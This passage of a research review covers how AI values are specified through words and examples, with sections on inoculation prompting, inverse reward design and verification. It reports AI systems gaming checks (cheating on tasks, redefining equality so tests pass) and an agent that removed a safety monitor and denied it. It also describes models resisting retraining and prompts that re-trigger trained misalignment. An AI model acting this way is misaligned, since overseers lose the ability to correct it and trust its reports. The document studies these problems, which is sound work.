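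The two accounts are compatible. The May results show that some training data generalize much better than others, and the model trained on test-like dilemmas is a clear case of poor generalization. These results come mostly from small and medium-sized models and a limited set of tests. The December assessment covers alignment training more broadly, and Anthropic had been using the better methods for many months by then. The assessment therefore suggests that these methods reduced the problem without solving it. The cheating described in the previous section also suggests this, since Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in nearly half of the tasks when nobody reminded it not to.

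OpenAI has had similar difficulties with its Model Spec. Constantin reports that OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the Spec's values. A week before publishing the revised Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Kutasov and colleagues warn that other developers may get different results because their base models and training systems differ. Some related work outside Anthropic suggests this concern is real. OpenAI researchers trained a model by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction, and its behaviour improved on several other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, improved in areas outside its training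 and became harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad character. The effects were much weaker on other models.

Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their training data may not have been good enough for the other models, and that newer models have less room to improve. The first explanation would fit the large effect of rewriting answers in Anthropic's experiments. But they studied rewards for good traits, so they did not test whether reasons or documents would have worked better.

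Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes an outside attempt to train a model on documents written by Claude Opus 5.5. The documents were meant to make the model accept correction, even in extreme cases. The model took on the other unusual beliefs that Lundqvist tried to teach it, but it never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents it was trained on. Lundqvist then found that Opus 5.5 had added an unrequested exception that lets a model decline to carry out a change it finds abhorrent.

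Lundqvist calls this highly anecdotal, and the exception may not fully explain the failure, since the model might have resisted this belief even without it. But if the exception did cause the failure, the model learned exactly what was in the documents. Developers who rely on one model to write training material for another would then have to check that material for changes to the principles, as well as checking the trained model's behaviour.

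## Using words and examples together

Anthropic already combines words and examples by training Claude on both documents and conversations. A learner can also use words to identify which features of an example matter, and examples to work out what a vague word means.

### Staying away from a laptop

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a mug of coffee across a table, with a laptop halfway along the direct path. The laptop's owner says, "Stay away from the laptop." The instruction identifies the object to avoid but doesn't specify a distance. Ten centimetres may be too close, but staying a metre away may take the mug past the edge of the table.

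The owner then takes hold of the arm and guides it round the laptop at a distance of 30 cm. Without the sentence, this demonstration could also mean that the owner wants the arm to come closer to them, or just likes curves. The sentence lets the robot ignore these explanations and learn from the path how far to stay from the laptop.

It can even estimate how much the owner cares. Say the direct path is 100 cm long and the detour consists of two straight lines. The extra distance is

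2√(50² + 30²) − 100 ≈ 17 cm

At that point, another centimetre of clearance would add about a centimetre of travel. If the owner chose the path deliberately, they must value a centimetre of clearance about as much as saving a centimetre of travel.

One sentence and one demonstration still leave open whether the mug's distance from the laptop should grow with the length of the path. If the direct path were twice as long, the same trade-off would put the mug 60 cm from the laptop, because the whole triangle would double in size. But the owner may want a safe distance of 30 cm, however long the path is. A second demonstration on the longer path would settle this, and so would the words "30 cm is always enough".

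### Masked IRL

People often leave out the object as well as the distance. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, studied a robot arm that has to deliver a mug when its user may say only "Stay away". Their system has three steps:

1. A language model receives the vague instruction, the path the user demonstrated and the shortest path between the same two points. It looks for a clearer instruction that would explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends away from the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop".
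2. A language model goes through the 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the robot's hand, the laptop and the person. It marks the ones that matter for the clarified instruction.
3. The system learns a reward function that explains the demonstrations and ignores the irrelevant numbers.

To make the reward function ignore them, training changes each irrelevant number at random and adds a penalty if the reward changes too:

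total loss = (failure to explain the demonstrations) + λ × (change in reward when irrelevant numbers change)

The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the penalty discourages the use of a number without forbidding it, the reward function can still use a number that the language model wrongly marked as irrelevant if the demonstrations support it strongly enough. The researchers also tried deleting the irrelevant numbers outright, which worked well with perfect marks but poorly with the language model's marks.

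In simulations, Hwang and colleagues measured how often the learned reward function picked the better of two paths. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than a system that received the same instructions without the marks. The other system needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it.

When the instructions were vague, the language model's suggestions included the intended meaning in 76.4% of cases, usually as the only suggestion. With vague instructions, 53% of the numbers that the model marked as relevant were relevant. Clarifying the instructions raised this to 71%, compared with 79% for instructions that were clear from the start.

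The instructions in this test were mildly vague. Each left out either the object, as in "Stay close", or the relation, as in "Table", and only one preference applied at a time. A demonstration that bends away from two objects at once would be harder to interpret.

### Steering and speaking

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined words with corrections in a driving simulator. When a driver steers away from a traffic cone, the car may also leave its lane and head for a puddle. A system that learns only from the steering may infer that the driver likes puddles. If the driver also says "Stay away from the cones", the system can attribute the correction to the cones.

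The system keeps a weight for each feature of a drive, such as the distance to cones, and adjusts the weights after every correction. Its rule amounts to a weighted average:

change in weight = κ × (change suggested by the words) + (1 − κ) × (change suggested by the steering)

κ = p / (p + v)

Here v is the system's uncertainty about what the words imply, and p is how freely the weight can move. Language models estimate both from the driver's remark and its context. The value of p is large for features the driver seems to be talking about and close to zero for others. A small p shrinks the change suggested by the steering, so the weight for puddles hardly moves.

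Suppose p is 1 for the cones, the words suggest raising their weight by 2, and the steering suggests raising it by 1. If the driver clearly says "Stay away from the cones", v might be 0.25. Then κ is 0.8 and the weight rises by 1.8. If the driver only says "Be careful", v might be 4. Then κ is 0.2 and the weight rises by 1.2, close to what the steering alone suggests.

In a simulated scene with a cone and a puddle, the average error in the learned weights was 0.59 with steering alone, 0.30 when words only determined which weights could change, and 0.08 with the full method. Language without the steering term did nearly as well as the full method across the simulations. But the simulated remarks were all about avoiding the cone, and the language models' input still included what the steering had changed.

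In a test with real drivers, fifteen people used a steering wheel and a microphone to teach the car a behaviour they had just watched. Some gave instructions that matched none of the system's features, such as "move to the right lane", and the system then relied more on the steering. It learned more accurately from steering and speech together than from either alone, and participants preferred the combination. The study was small, and many participants had a technical background, but the result fits the finding that a partial description becomes more valuable once examples fill in the rest.

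### The same code with a different request

In these robot experiments, words describe what the person wants. Words can also change what an example teaches by giving a reason for it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Betley and other researchers published in 2025. They trained a model on requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on bad behaviour in one narrow task leads to worse behaviour in many others.

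The researchers trained another model on the same flawed code, but this time the users in the training examples asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. This model did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that secretly giving people unsafe code makes an assistant seem malicious, while giving a teacher the requested examples does not.

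A pragmatic listener reasons in a similar way, though the comparison holds even if the model does not reason explicitly. Training favours whatever change makes the answers more likely, and when the request already explains their flaws, giving the model a malicious character makes them only slightly more likely.

The teaching context did not remove the problem completely. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and then asked ordinary questions in a frame that resembled the training requests, such as "I'm preparing materials for my class." The model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this frame and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers, with or without the frame. With GPT-4o, the rate in the teaching frame was only 0.3%.

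### Inoculation prompting

Developers can use this effect deliberately. If their training examples contain a behaviour they do not want, they can add an instruction to produce it, train on the examples, and then remove the instruction. Two groups proposed this in October 2025 and called it inoculation prompting.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a model trained on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. If every training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers in English when that sentence is absent, but still often uses capitals.

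Their explanation is that training changes a model most when the model gave the examples a low probability. A model that has just read that it always speaks Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training does little to make Spanish its general habit. The prompt doesn't mention the capital letters in the examples, so the model has to learn to use those through training.

The meaning of an inoculation prompt seems to affect whether it works. Tan and colleagues tested whether any fixed sentence would do, since the model could learn to misbehave only when it sees that sentence. They tried a sentence about writing code that resembled a working prompt but did not mention errors, and it did not prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar test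 with a character who wrote in capitals had a weaker effect.

A single prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three sets of examples, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each set. One set contained only unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the technique on four kinds of flawed training data. In one, every programming solution was written to pass a visible test without solving the problem. With the best two of the four inoculation prompts, a model trained on these solutions solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It seems to have learned to write code from the examples without learning to cheat.

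The more strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. This gives a way to choose prompts before training with them. But small changes in wording could matter a great deal. To stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In two of the six models tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request.

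Later studies report large effects. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in three models from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 75–90% reduction when Anthropic researchers used the technique in reinforcement learning.

### How the behaviour returns

Inoculation makes a behaviour depend on a request, so repeating the request can bring the behaviour back. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated models with the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a prompt and 48.1% of the time with that sentence.

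That result is unsurprising, since the sentence is a request for malice. Harmless prompts can have the same effect, which is more worrying. Tan and colleagues found that "You write secure code" could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers from similar models by telling them to be truth-seeking or honest. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

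After a model is inoculated with an instruction, the opposite instruction can also trigger the trained behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching facts about Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. When questions used the same format as those 90, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of the ten gave the name Hitler at most 1% of the time. With the prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. The rate was also substantial with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although it varied widely between models.

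Kwon and colleagues investigated why only some prompts bring the behaviour back. They compared each prompt with the inoculation prompt, both in its wording and in the pattern of activity it produced inside the model. For misalignment, internal similarity correlated with how often the behaviour returned at 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.51 to 0.67 for similarity of wording. For a habit of writing in capitals, internal similarity was an even better predictor, while similarity of wording did not help predict the behaviour's return. Two sentences with opposite meanings can apparently put a model in much the same state. These results are correlations, so they do not prove that this state causes the behaviour.

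A standard test that finds no sign of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a model has not learned it. Developers also need to test the model with prompts that resemble its training.

### Refinements in 2026

Researchers have tried several ways to make inoculation more selective. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that standard inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted behaviour. They therefore kept a few clean examples, 5% of the total, and paired them with varied prompts that did not request it. They repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training, and inoculated the rest. Across six tests, models trained this way showed the unwanted behaviour less often under other prompts than models trained with standard inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted behaviour. Putting flawed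 examples among the clean ones brought much of the problem back.

Another approach makes the request harder to repeat by accident. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the English name of the unwanted behaviour with a coined word. When users typed the English name, at most 8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 12% to 32% for a method that used the English name in training. In one of the three model families, the coined word also weakened the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that a model could respond more to a coined word than to its meaning in context, so negating the prompt often still led to misbehaviour.

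Instead of using a prompt, Riché and colleagues trained a small set of parameters to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached it to the model during the main training, and then removed it. This works even for behaviour that no prompt can bring out, such as writing in a cipher the model does not yet know. It also left fewer unexpected triggers than a prompt did. Its average results over nine tests looked better than those of inoculation prompting, but the uncertainty was too large to tell by how much.

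Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated in nearly all tasks when the training instruction was present and almost never without it. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated in 23% to 45% of programming tasks, depending on the prompt. Reinforcement learning may have an advantage because the model produces its own examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. Harmless and opposite prompts then no longer triggered misalignment, but the original prompt still did in 11.6% of answers.

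Suppressing a bad behaviour also does not teach a model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that models inoculated against agreeing with users' mistakes still rarely corrected them. If none of the examples shows a correction, the model has little from which to learn to make one.

### When words and examples conflict

Inoculation works partly by removing the conflict that arises when examples contain cheating and instructions forbid it. Wichers and colleagues keep the examples and change the instructions to request the cheating. When such a conflict remains, examples and rewards tend to override words in training, as they did when instructions prohibited cheating and when statements contradicted a model's examples.

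When an instruction and a demonstration conflict, which one should prevail depends on why they conflict. Suppose a laptop's owner tells a robot to "stay well away from it" and then guides the robot's arm past the laptop, 10 cm away from it. The owner may mean 10 cm by "well away", in which case the demonstration defines the words. Perhaps a cup blocked the wider path, and the words express the owner's wish better than the demonstration does. Or the owner's hand may have slipped. The robot can check whether a wider path was free and whether the owner guides the arm past at the same distance next time.

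QuickLAP's weighted average handles contradictions between words and steering badly. If the words suggest raising the weight for cones by 2, the steering suggests lowering it by 2, and κ is 0.5, the changes cancel out and the car drives as before, even though the driver has just intervened. A language model given both the remark and the correction might detect the mismatch and give the words less weight, but Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the model's confidence is accurate. The words and steering in their simulations also had the same purpose, so the results do not show how well the method works when the two contradict each other.

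A better rule would depend on what the conflict is about. The learner should usually rely on words for which things matter and what is forbidden, because a demonstration is consistent with too many goals to settle either. It should usually rely on demonstrations for matters of degree and for details that people follow without mentioning, as most people did when they arranged coloured blocks. If words and demonstrations conflict over whether something is allowed at all, the learner should ask.

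A model in training usually cannot ask what to do when its instructions and examples conflict, so its developers have to resolve the conflict. If a constitution calls for honesty and the examples contain flattery, they should correct the examples, since training will otherwise favour the flattery. If there are too many examples to correct, a prompt that accounts for the flattery is better than none, but the model may still learn to flatter whenever a prompt resembles the one used in training.

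## Specifying values when examples are few and mistakes are grave

Developers can correct bad examples only if they have examples of the situations that matter. They may have none for the gravest mistakes, because the situations where those mistakes could happen are too rare to appear in ordinary data and too dangerous to create on purpose.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance at 5%:

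(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If 300 parachutes all open, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 will fail. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, we need about three million trials without a failure. If it fails once, we need about 4.7 million trials.

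Drug companies face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in their trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use 3/n to put an upper limit on the risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding that a drug is safe because no harm was recorded, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to tests of values, because a grader who doesn't recognise harmful answers will record no failures, however many answers the system gives.

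In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) studied how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, it would take 275 million miles without a failure to show that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the industry needs other ways to establish safety.

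Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high, because an assistant that makes ten million decisions a day would fail ten times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the cases we care about. The CoinRun agent could have completed three million levels without a failure, and no one would have learned what it would do once the coin moved. Near-copies of one conversation provide much less evidence than the same number of independent conversations. A person who wants to cause harm will look for situations where the system fails, so they will meet failures far more often than the average failure rate implies.

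Rare dangers are hard to train for as well as to test for. If a danger comes up once in a million situations, a random set of 100,000 examples has a 90% chance of not including it.

Good demonstrations can make this worse, because experts avoid disasters. *Goal completion*, a post about learning goals from behaviour, gives the example of a rocket that has to dock at a space station. Each turn of delay carries a penalty of 1 point. An acceleration of 2 makes some passengers uncomfortable and carries a penalty of 10, while an acceleration of 3 kills some of them and carries a penalty of 1,000. The experts never accelerate by more than 1, although accelerating by 2 would get them there three turns sooner. A learner can infer that stronger acceleration isn't worth the time it saves, but it can't tell that 2 is unpleasant and 3 is lethal. If the rocket later has to deliver urgent medical supplies,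 so that each turn matters far more, the learner may choose the lethal acceleration.

### Describing a danger in advance

The post proposes telling the learner what the demonstrations leave out. For example, actuaries may already have worked out how discomfort and injury compare with death, and the learner can use their figure without observing any deaths.

A learner still has to turn the description into behaviour. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, set out one way to do this. A rule such as "Do not reveal private data" becomes a cost function, which gives each action a number for how badly it breaks the rule. The agent then tries to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the cost within a limit H:

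maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ H

E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Keeping cost apart from reward prevents the agent from trading one for the other. Suppose a delivery robot gets 10 points per parcel and loses 100 for revealing a customer's data. If revealing the data lets it deliver eleven more parcels, it gains 10 points overall. With a separate limit on cost, no number of parcels can make up for going over the limit.

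A rare disaster can have the same average loss as a small lapse that happens every time. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 has an average loss of 1, the same as losing 1 every time. Chua and colleagues therefore also use conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 1% of outcomes, the average loss is still 1 for the small lapse but 100 for the rare disaster. This measure helps only if the agent knows that the disaster can happen and roughly how often.

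In a small text-based navigation game, the agent broke the rules less often than before when the danger zones moved, and a small language model trained with the learned constraints never broke them. But the method learns its constraints from good and bad demonstrations, including a bad one in which a player drinks a poisonous potion and dies, so it doesn't apply to dangers that nobody has demonstrated. A rule stated in words avoids this problem, as long as it is translated correctly into costs.

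The learner also has to recognise the danger when it appears. *Value generalisation 2*, a post on how AI systems extend values to new situations, illustrates the difficulty with an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes replied by holding up a plucked chicken. Claude Fable 5 was given a version without the word "chicken", in which Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model judged that the fellow was clearly human and recommended using a chicken to make the point instead. This was a single trial, but people who want to get round a rule have good reason to describe their case in a similarly misleading way.

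A description can also be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that, without examples, even a 10% chance that a description is irrelevant removes most of its value.

### Judging imagined situations

People can judge a dangerous situation without anyone being in it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) builds a method called ReQueST on this idea and explains it with the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway train from one group of people towards another. One person would always save the larger group, and another would never divert the train towards anyone. They make the same choice whenever one track is empty or the smaller group is already in the train's path. To tell them apart, a learner has to ask about the case where diverting the train would kill some people but save more. Ordinary data may never include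 this case, so the learner has to make it up.

ReQueST works as follows:

1. A program explores the environment at random and learns to predict what each action leads to.
2. It uses these predictions to generate imagined sequences of events.
3. A person labels each step in a sequence as good, neutral or unsafe, and a reward model learns from the labels. The program repeats the second and third steps until the person is satisfied.
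4. An agent then uses the reward model to choose its actions.

The program looks for four kinds of sequence. It picks some because several versions of the reward model disagree about them, and others because they are very unlike anything the person has judged. It also picks sequences that the reward model rates very highly, since the person may spot one that doesn't deserve it, and sequences that the model rates very low, to check whether its idea of danger is right. If J measures how useful a sequence τ would be in one of these ways, and p(τ) is how likely the sequence is to occur, the program chooses the τ that maximises

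J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

A high λ keeps the sequences realistic, while a low one lets the program invent strange situations.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap on a simple map. During training it started near the goal and far from the trap, but in the final test it started near the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without entering any of them, and its agent never fell into the trap. Methods that used feedback only on situations the agent had actually been in didn't learn of any unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

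Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that imagined situations would help, and their users were programs that had the right labels. In another test, the learner had to classify handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training in an environment that contained only 5 to 9. ReQueST did much better than the alternatives, but the program that generated its images had trained on many examples of all ten digits, so it could show the user a 3. A program that has trained on nothing like a certain danger is much less likely to generate an example of it.

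Another problem is that the right degree of realism depends on the task. On the map, the method had to generate positions that the agent could not have reached in training. In a car-racing game, where strange images can be hard for a user to interpret, it worked best when it kept to events that could really happen. The random exploration in the first step may also be dangerous, although the program could learn from safe demonstrations and records of past accidents instead.

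Language models have made it much easier to invent situations, such as the synthetic dilemmas that Anthropic uses as training data. But someone still has to judge those situations correctly, and people may not know what they would want in one that nobody has ever faced.

### Treating a stated goal as evidence

People usually write down a goal with some situations in mind, and it may be a poor guide in other situations. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a machine should take this into account. In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot, Rob, which has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects Rob to meet only grass and dirt paths, so she doesn't think about lava. When Rob comes across lava, a literal reading of the reward function gives no reason to avoid it.

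Inverse reward design treats Alice's reward function as evidence of what she wants. It assumes that she is likely to write a function if it leads to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind:

P(stated function | true function) ∝ exp(β × V)

V measures how well Rob would do in that environment, judged by the true reward function, if it followed the stated one. β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Rob can then work backwards from what she wrote to what she might have meant. Since her environment had no lava, a function that penalises lava would have led to the same behaviour there as one that rewards it, so Rob should consider both possible.

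This is the reasoning of a pragmatic listener, applied to a reward function instead of a sentence. But Rob needs caution as well as doubt to stay out of the lava. Suppose a step on dirt is worth −1, and Rob can either take four steps on dirt and one on lava, or go round in eight steps on dirt. Suppose Rob also thinks a step on lava is equally likely to be worth −100, 0 or 100. The average is 0, so the direct route looks better on average, at −4 compared with −8. If Rob compares the worst plausible results instead, the direct route scores −104 and Rob goes round.

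In simulations, a robot that combined this inference with caution usually avoided the lava, even when it had no sensor for lava and worked from 50 raw measurements of the ground. It also avoided a form of cheating in a test with two sensors. Their readings had matched for every kind of ground in training, but in the test, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The robot went to a place that registered as the target on both. The method did less well when a program first sorted the ground into known types, because the robot then had to reason about the program's categories instead of the raw measurements. This made it harder to find a reward function that fitted and to work out how uncertain to be about it.

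Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that Rob's caution would make it avoid anything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, and they expect that asking Alice follow-up questions will be essential. Giving Rob more evidence would also reduce the uncertainty. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments, and the robot looks for a goal that would explain them all. The designers found this easier than writing a single function for all the environments, and the robot performed better.

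The method also requires Rob to know which environment Alice had in mind, and to have the right concepts. If Rob sees the ground only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no simple combination of those numbers will match what Alice wants. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the robot's policy as preferring actions whose value varies little between the possible reward functions. If the right function isn't among them, they may all give a high value to an action that Alice would hate.

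A language model could similarly treat its written principles as good evidence about the cases their writers discussed and weaker evidence about others. But documents rarely list every situation their writers considered, and almost any real situation is new in some way. A model that became cautious whenever anything was new would be useless, so it needs a way to identify which differences matter.

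### Fixed prohibitions

A developer can also rule out some actions however the model evaluates their consequences. In Chua and colleagues' terms, this means setting the limit on cost to zero.

A prohibition does not depend on an estimate of the risk. Suppose an action would gain 20 points, but the agent estimates a 1% chance that it will cause a disaster and lose 1,000. The expected loss is 10, which is less than the gain, so the agent goes ahead. If the true chance is 5%, the expected loss is 50 and the agent has made a serious mistake. Estimates are least reliable for rare disasters, because no realistic amount of data can distinguish a risk of one in a million from no risk at all. A prohibition is also harder to argue with. Somebody who wants help with a weapon might persuade a model that the danger is small, but the prohibition applies however small the danger seems. Askell and Carlsmith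 give similar reasons for the short list of things that Claude should never do.

An advantage of prohibitions is that they can't conflict if they only forbid actions, because an agent can obey them all by doing nothing. Duties to prevent harm can conflict, since preventing one harm may mean causing another. But doing nothing is not always safe. A robot that stops halfway through moving a patient, or a system that stops controlling a power grid, may cause the disaster its developers feared.

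Nearly every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. A chemistry lesson, for example, might one day help a poisoner. A prohibition that covered every such chance would forbid almost everything, so whoever writes it has to draw a line. Cases near that line are vague, and the agent must recognise which side each one falls on. The agent may also follow the wording but defeat the purpose, like the programming agents that left the tests alone but redefined equality so that the tests would pass.

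A fixed prohibition will sometimes be wrong. The agent will refuse even in an unforeseen case where the forbidden action would save lives. This is acceptable if such cases are much rarer than cases where the agent would wrongly believe it had found an exception. Fixed prohibitions therefore suit a small number of actions that are almost never justified and do enormous harm when they go wrong, but they are a poor way to specify everything else people care about.

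### Deferring to a person

An agent that can't tell whether an action is allowed can ask. If p is the chance that acting would be a mistake, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of asking, then asking is worthwhile when

p × L > c

When a mistake would be very grave, an agent should ask a person about even very small risks. For example, if asking a question loses the agent 1 point and a disaster loses it a million, the agent should ask whenever it thinks the chance of disaster is higher than one in a million, assuming the person will give the right answer.

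The rule relies on the agent's own estimate of p, which may be far too low when the agent has misunderstood something, as with the CoinRun agent that asked for help too late. According to *Value generalisation 2*, noticing that a situation is new is the first step in extending values to it, and is useful even if the agent then only stops or calls a person. An agent that can also say which features of the situation its usual categories miss will get a better answer.

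A system that is good at noticing danger can still ask too many questions. Suppose an assistant makes a million decisions a day, one of which is dangerous. If it always flags the dangerous one but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it will ask roughly 10,000 questions a day, and only one will matter. The people who answer will probably get used to approving everything. If the assistant flagged only 0.01% of harmless decisions, they would get about 100 questions a day and could give each one some thought.

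People also depend on the system's description. Somebody who hears about a "small pale fellow" and never sees the chicken may give the same wrong answer as the model. Some decisions can't wait for an answer, such as whether a car should brake, so a developer has to choose in advance what the system does if nobody replies.

### Can prior knowledge make a few examples enough?

Children see only a small sample of moral behaviour, yet they come to apply moral rules to situations they have never met. Kleiman-Weiner (2017) points out that the decisions children observe reflect adults' moral theories only indirectly and with a lot of noise. Kleiman-Weiner proposes that children learn from these decisions by assuming that each person gives weights to a few abstract principles about whose interests count and how much. A child who assumes this has only a few weights to learn, and so needs fewer examples.

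Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued in 2016 that people can infer the scope of a moral rule from a few cases, using what psychologists call the size principle. Suppose a child sees adults scold people for dropping litter. A narrow rule would forbid only dropping litter, while a broad one would also forbid leaving other people's litter on the ground. If the broad rule covers twice as many kinds of behaviour, and examples are random samples of what the rule forbids, each example of dropping litter is twice as likely under the narrow rule. After five such examples and no others, the odds in favour of the narrow rule have risen by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so the child can conclude without being told that leaving other people's litter is allowed.

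This explains how people learn so much from so little, but the same reasoning is dangerous when some violations are rare. Suppose the broad rule is the right one, and only one violation in a thousand is of the second kind. Five examples would then include none of that kind 99.5% of the time. A learner that expected to see both kinds equally often would take this as strong evidence that the second kind was allowed, when its teachers had simply never had occasion to mention it.

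*Communicating concepts in value learning* also observes that people need far fewer examples than machines that learn from labelled data, and suggests that machines might fill the gaps by watching the world. It warns that a learner trained on people's labels may end up pursuing "stuff that humans can be convinced is good". A comment on the post describes an AI with superhuman engineering skill that has seen millions of good and bad burritos and has to make another good one. It might make one that resembles the good examples except for a newly invented poison, which appears in none of the bad ones. The post's author replies that they would trust the AI more if it had also seen what happens to people who eat burritos.

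A modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about what happens to people who eat poison, so it starts with much more relevant knowledge than a learner trained only on scans of burritos. But knowledge about the world doesn't settle what to value. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, raised this doubt about few-shot learning (learning from only a few examples) in 2018. A few examples of human behaviour fit many generalizations, including what people do, what they say they want and what they would approve of. The machine needs more information to determine which one to act on, and Steiner argued that this information has to come from people, even if they build it into the algorithm.

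In a comment on Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity*, a more optimistic reader argues that the complexity of human values means a learner needs proportionally more data but doesn't face a different kind of problem. That seems right if the data vary in every way that matters. But if eighteen things matter and only seventeen of them vary in the examples, more examples of the same kind will never reveal the eighteenth. Prior knowledge might reveal it, if the learner has read about it elsewhere and understands that it applies here.

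### A driving test for values

A learner may infer the wrong values from a few examples, so someone should check its values before it acts. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short test that a person could give to any robot. They count a robot as aligned in an environment if every action it might take there is optimal under the person's reward function.

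The test relies on the fact that a robot can have different numbers from the person and still make the same choices. For each situation, let a be the best action by the person's reward function and b a worse one. Φ(a) and Φ(b) list how much of each feature, such as speed or risk, the robot can expect after each action. If w is the list of weights that the robot gives these features, it passes when

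w · (Φ(a) − Φ(b)) > 0

for every such pair. This means that the robot also prefers the better action each time. The examiner works out the conditions once and can use them for every robot. If the robot can report its weights, a single question is enough. The examiner can also ask how the robot values certain situations, or which of two courses of action it prefers.

Suppose a guide values each point of a mushroom's flavour at 1 and poison at −1,000. In the guide's wood, the poisonous mushrooms have a flavour of 9, and there is always a safe one with a flavour of 2. A robot that values poison at only −8 rates the poisonous mushrooms at 9 − 8 = 1, so it takes the safe one and passes the test for this wood. In another wood, the poisonous mushrooms have a flavour of 12. The robot, with the same values, rates them at 4 and will pick them.

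The examiner can avoid this by including the second wood in the test, but only if someone thinks of it. Brown and colleagues also prove that an examiner who can design the environments could verify a robot's alignment across an infinite family of them by watching it in just two. Learning the robot's reward function would take more observations, because the examiner would need the numbers themselves and not just a yes or no.

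These results rest on strong assumptions. The person must know their own reward function, and the robot must always choose the best action under its own. Both reward functions must be weighted sums of the same features. If the examiner can only ask what the robot would do in given situations, an exact test is impossible. Brown and colleagues also tried approximate tests for people who can't state their reward function, but these lack the same guarantee.

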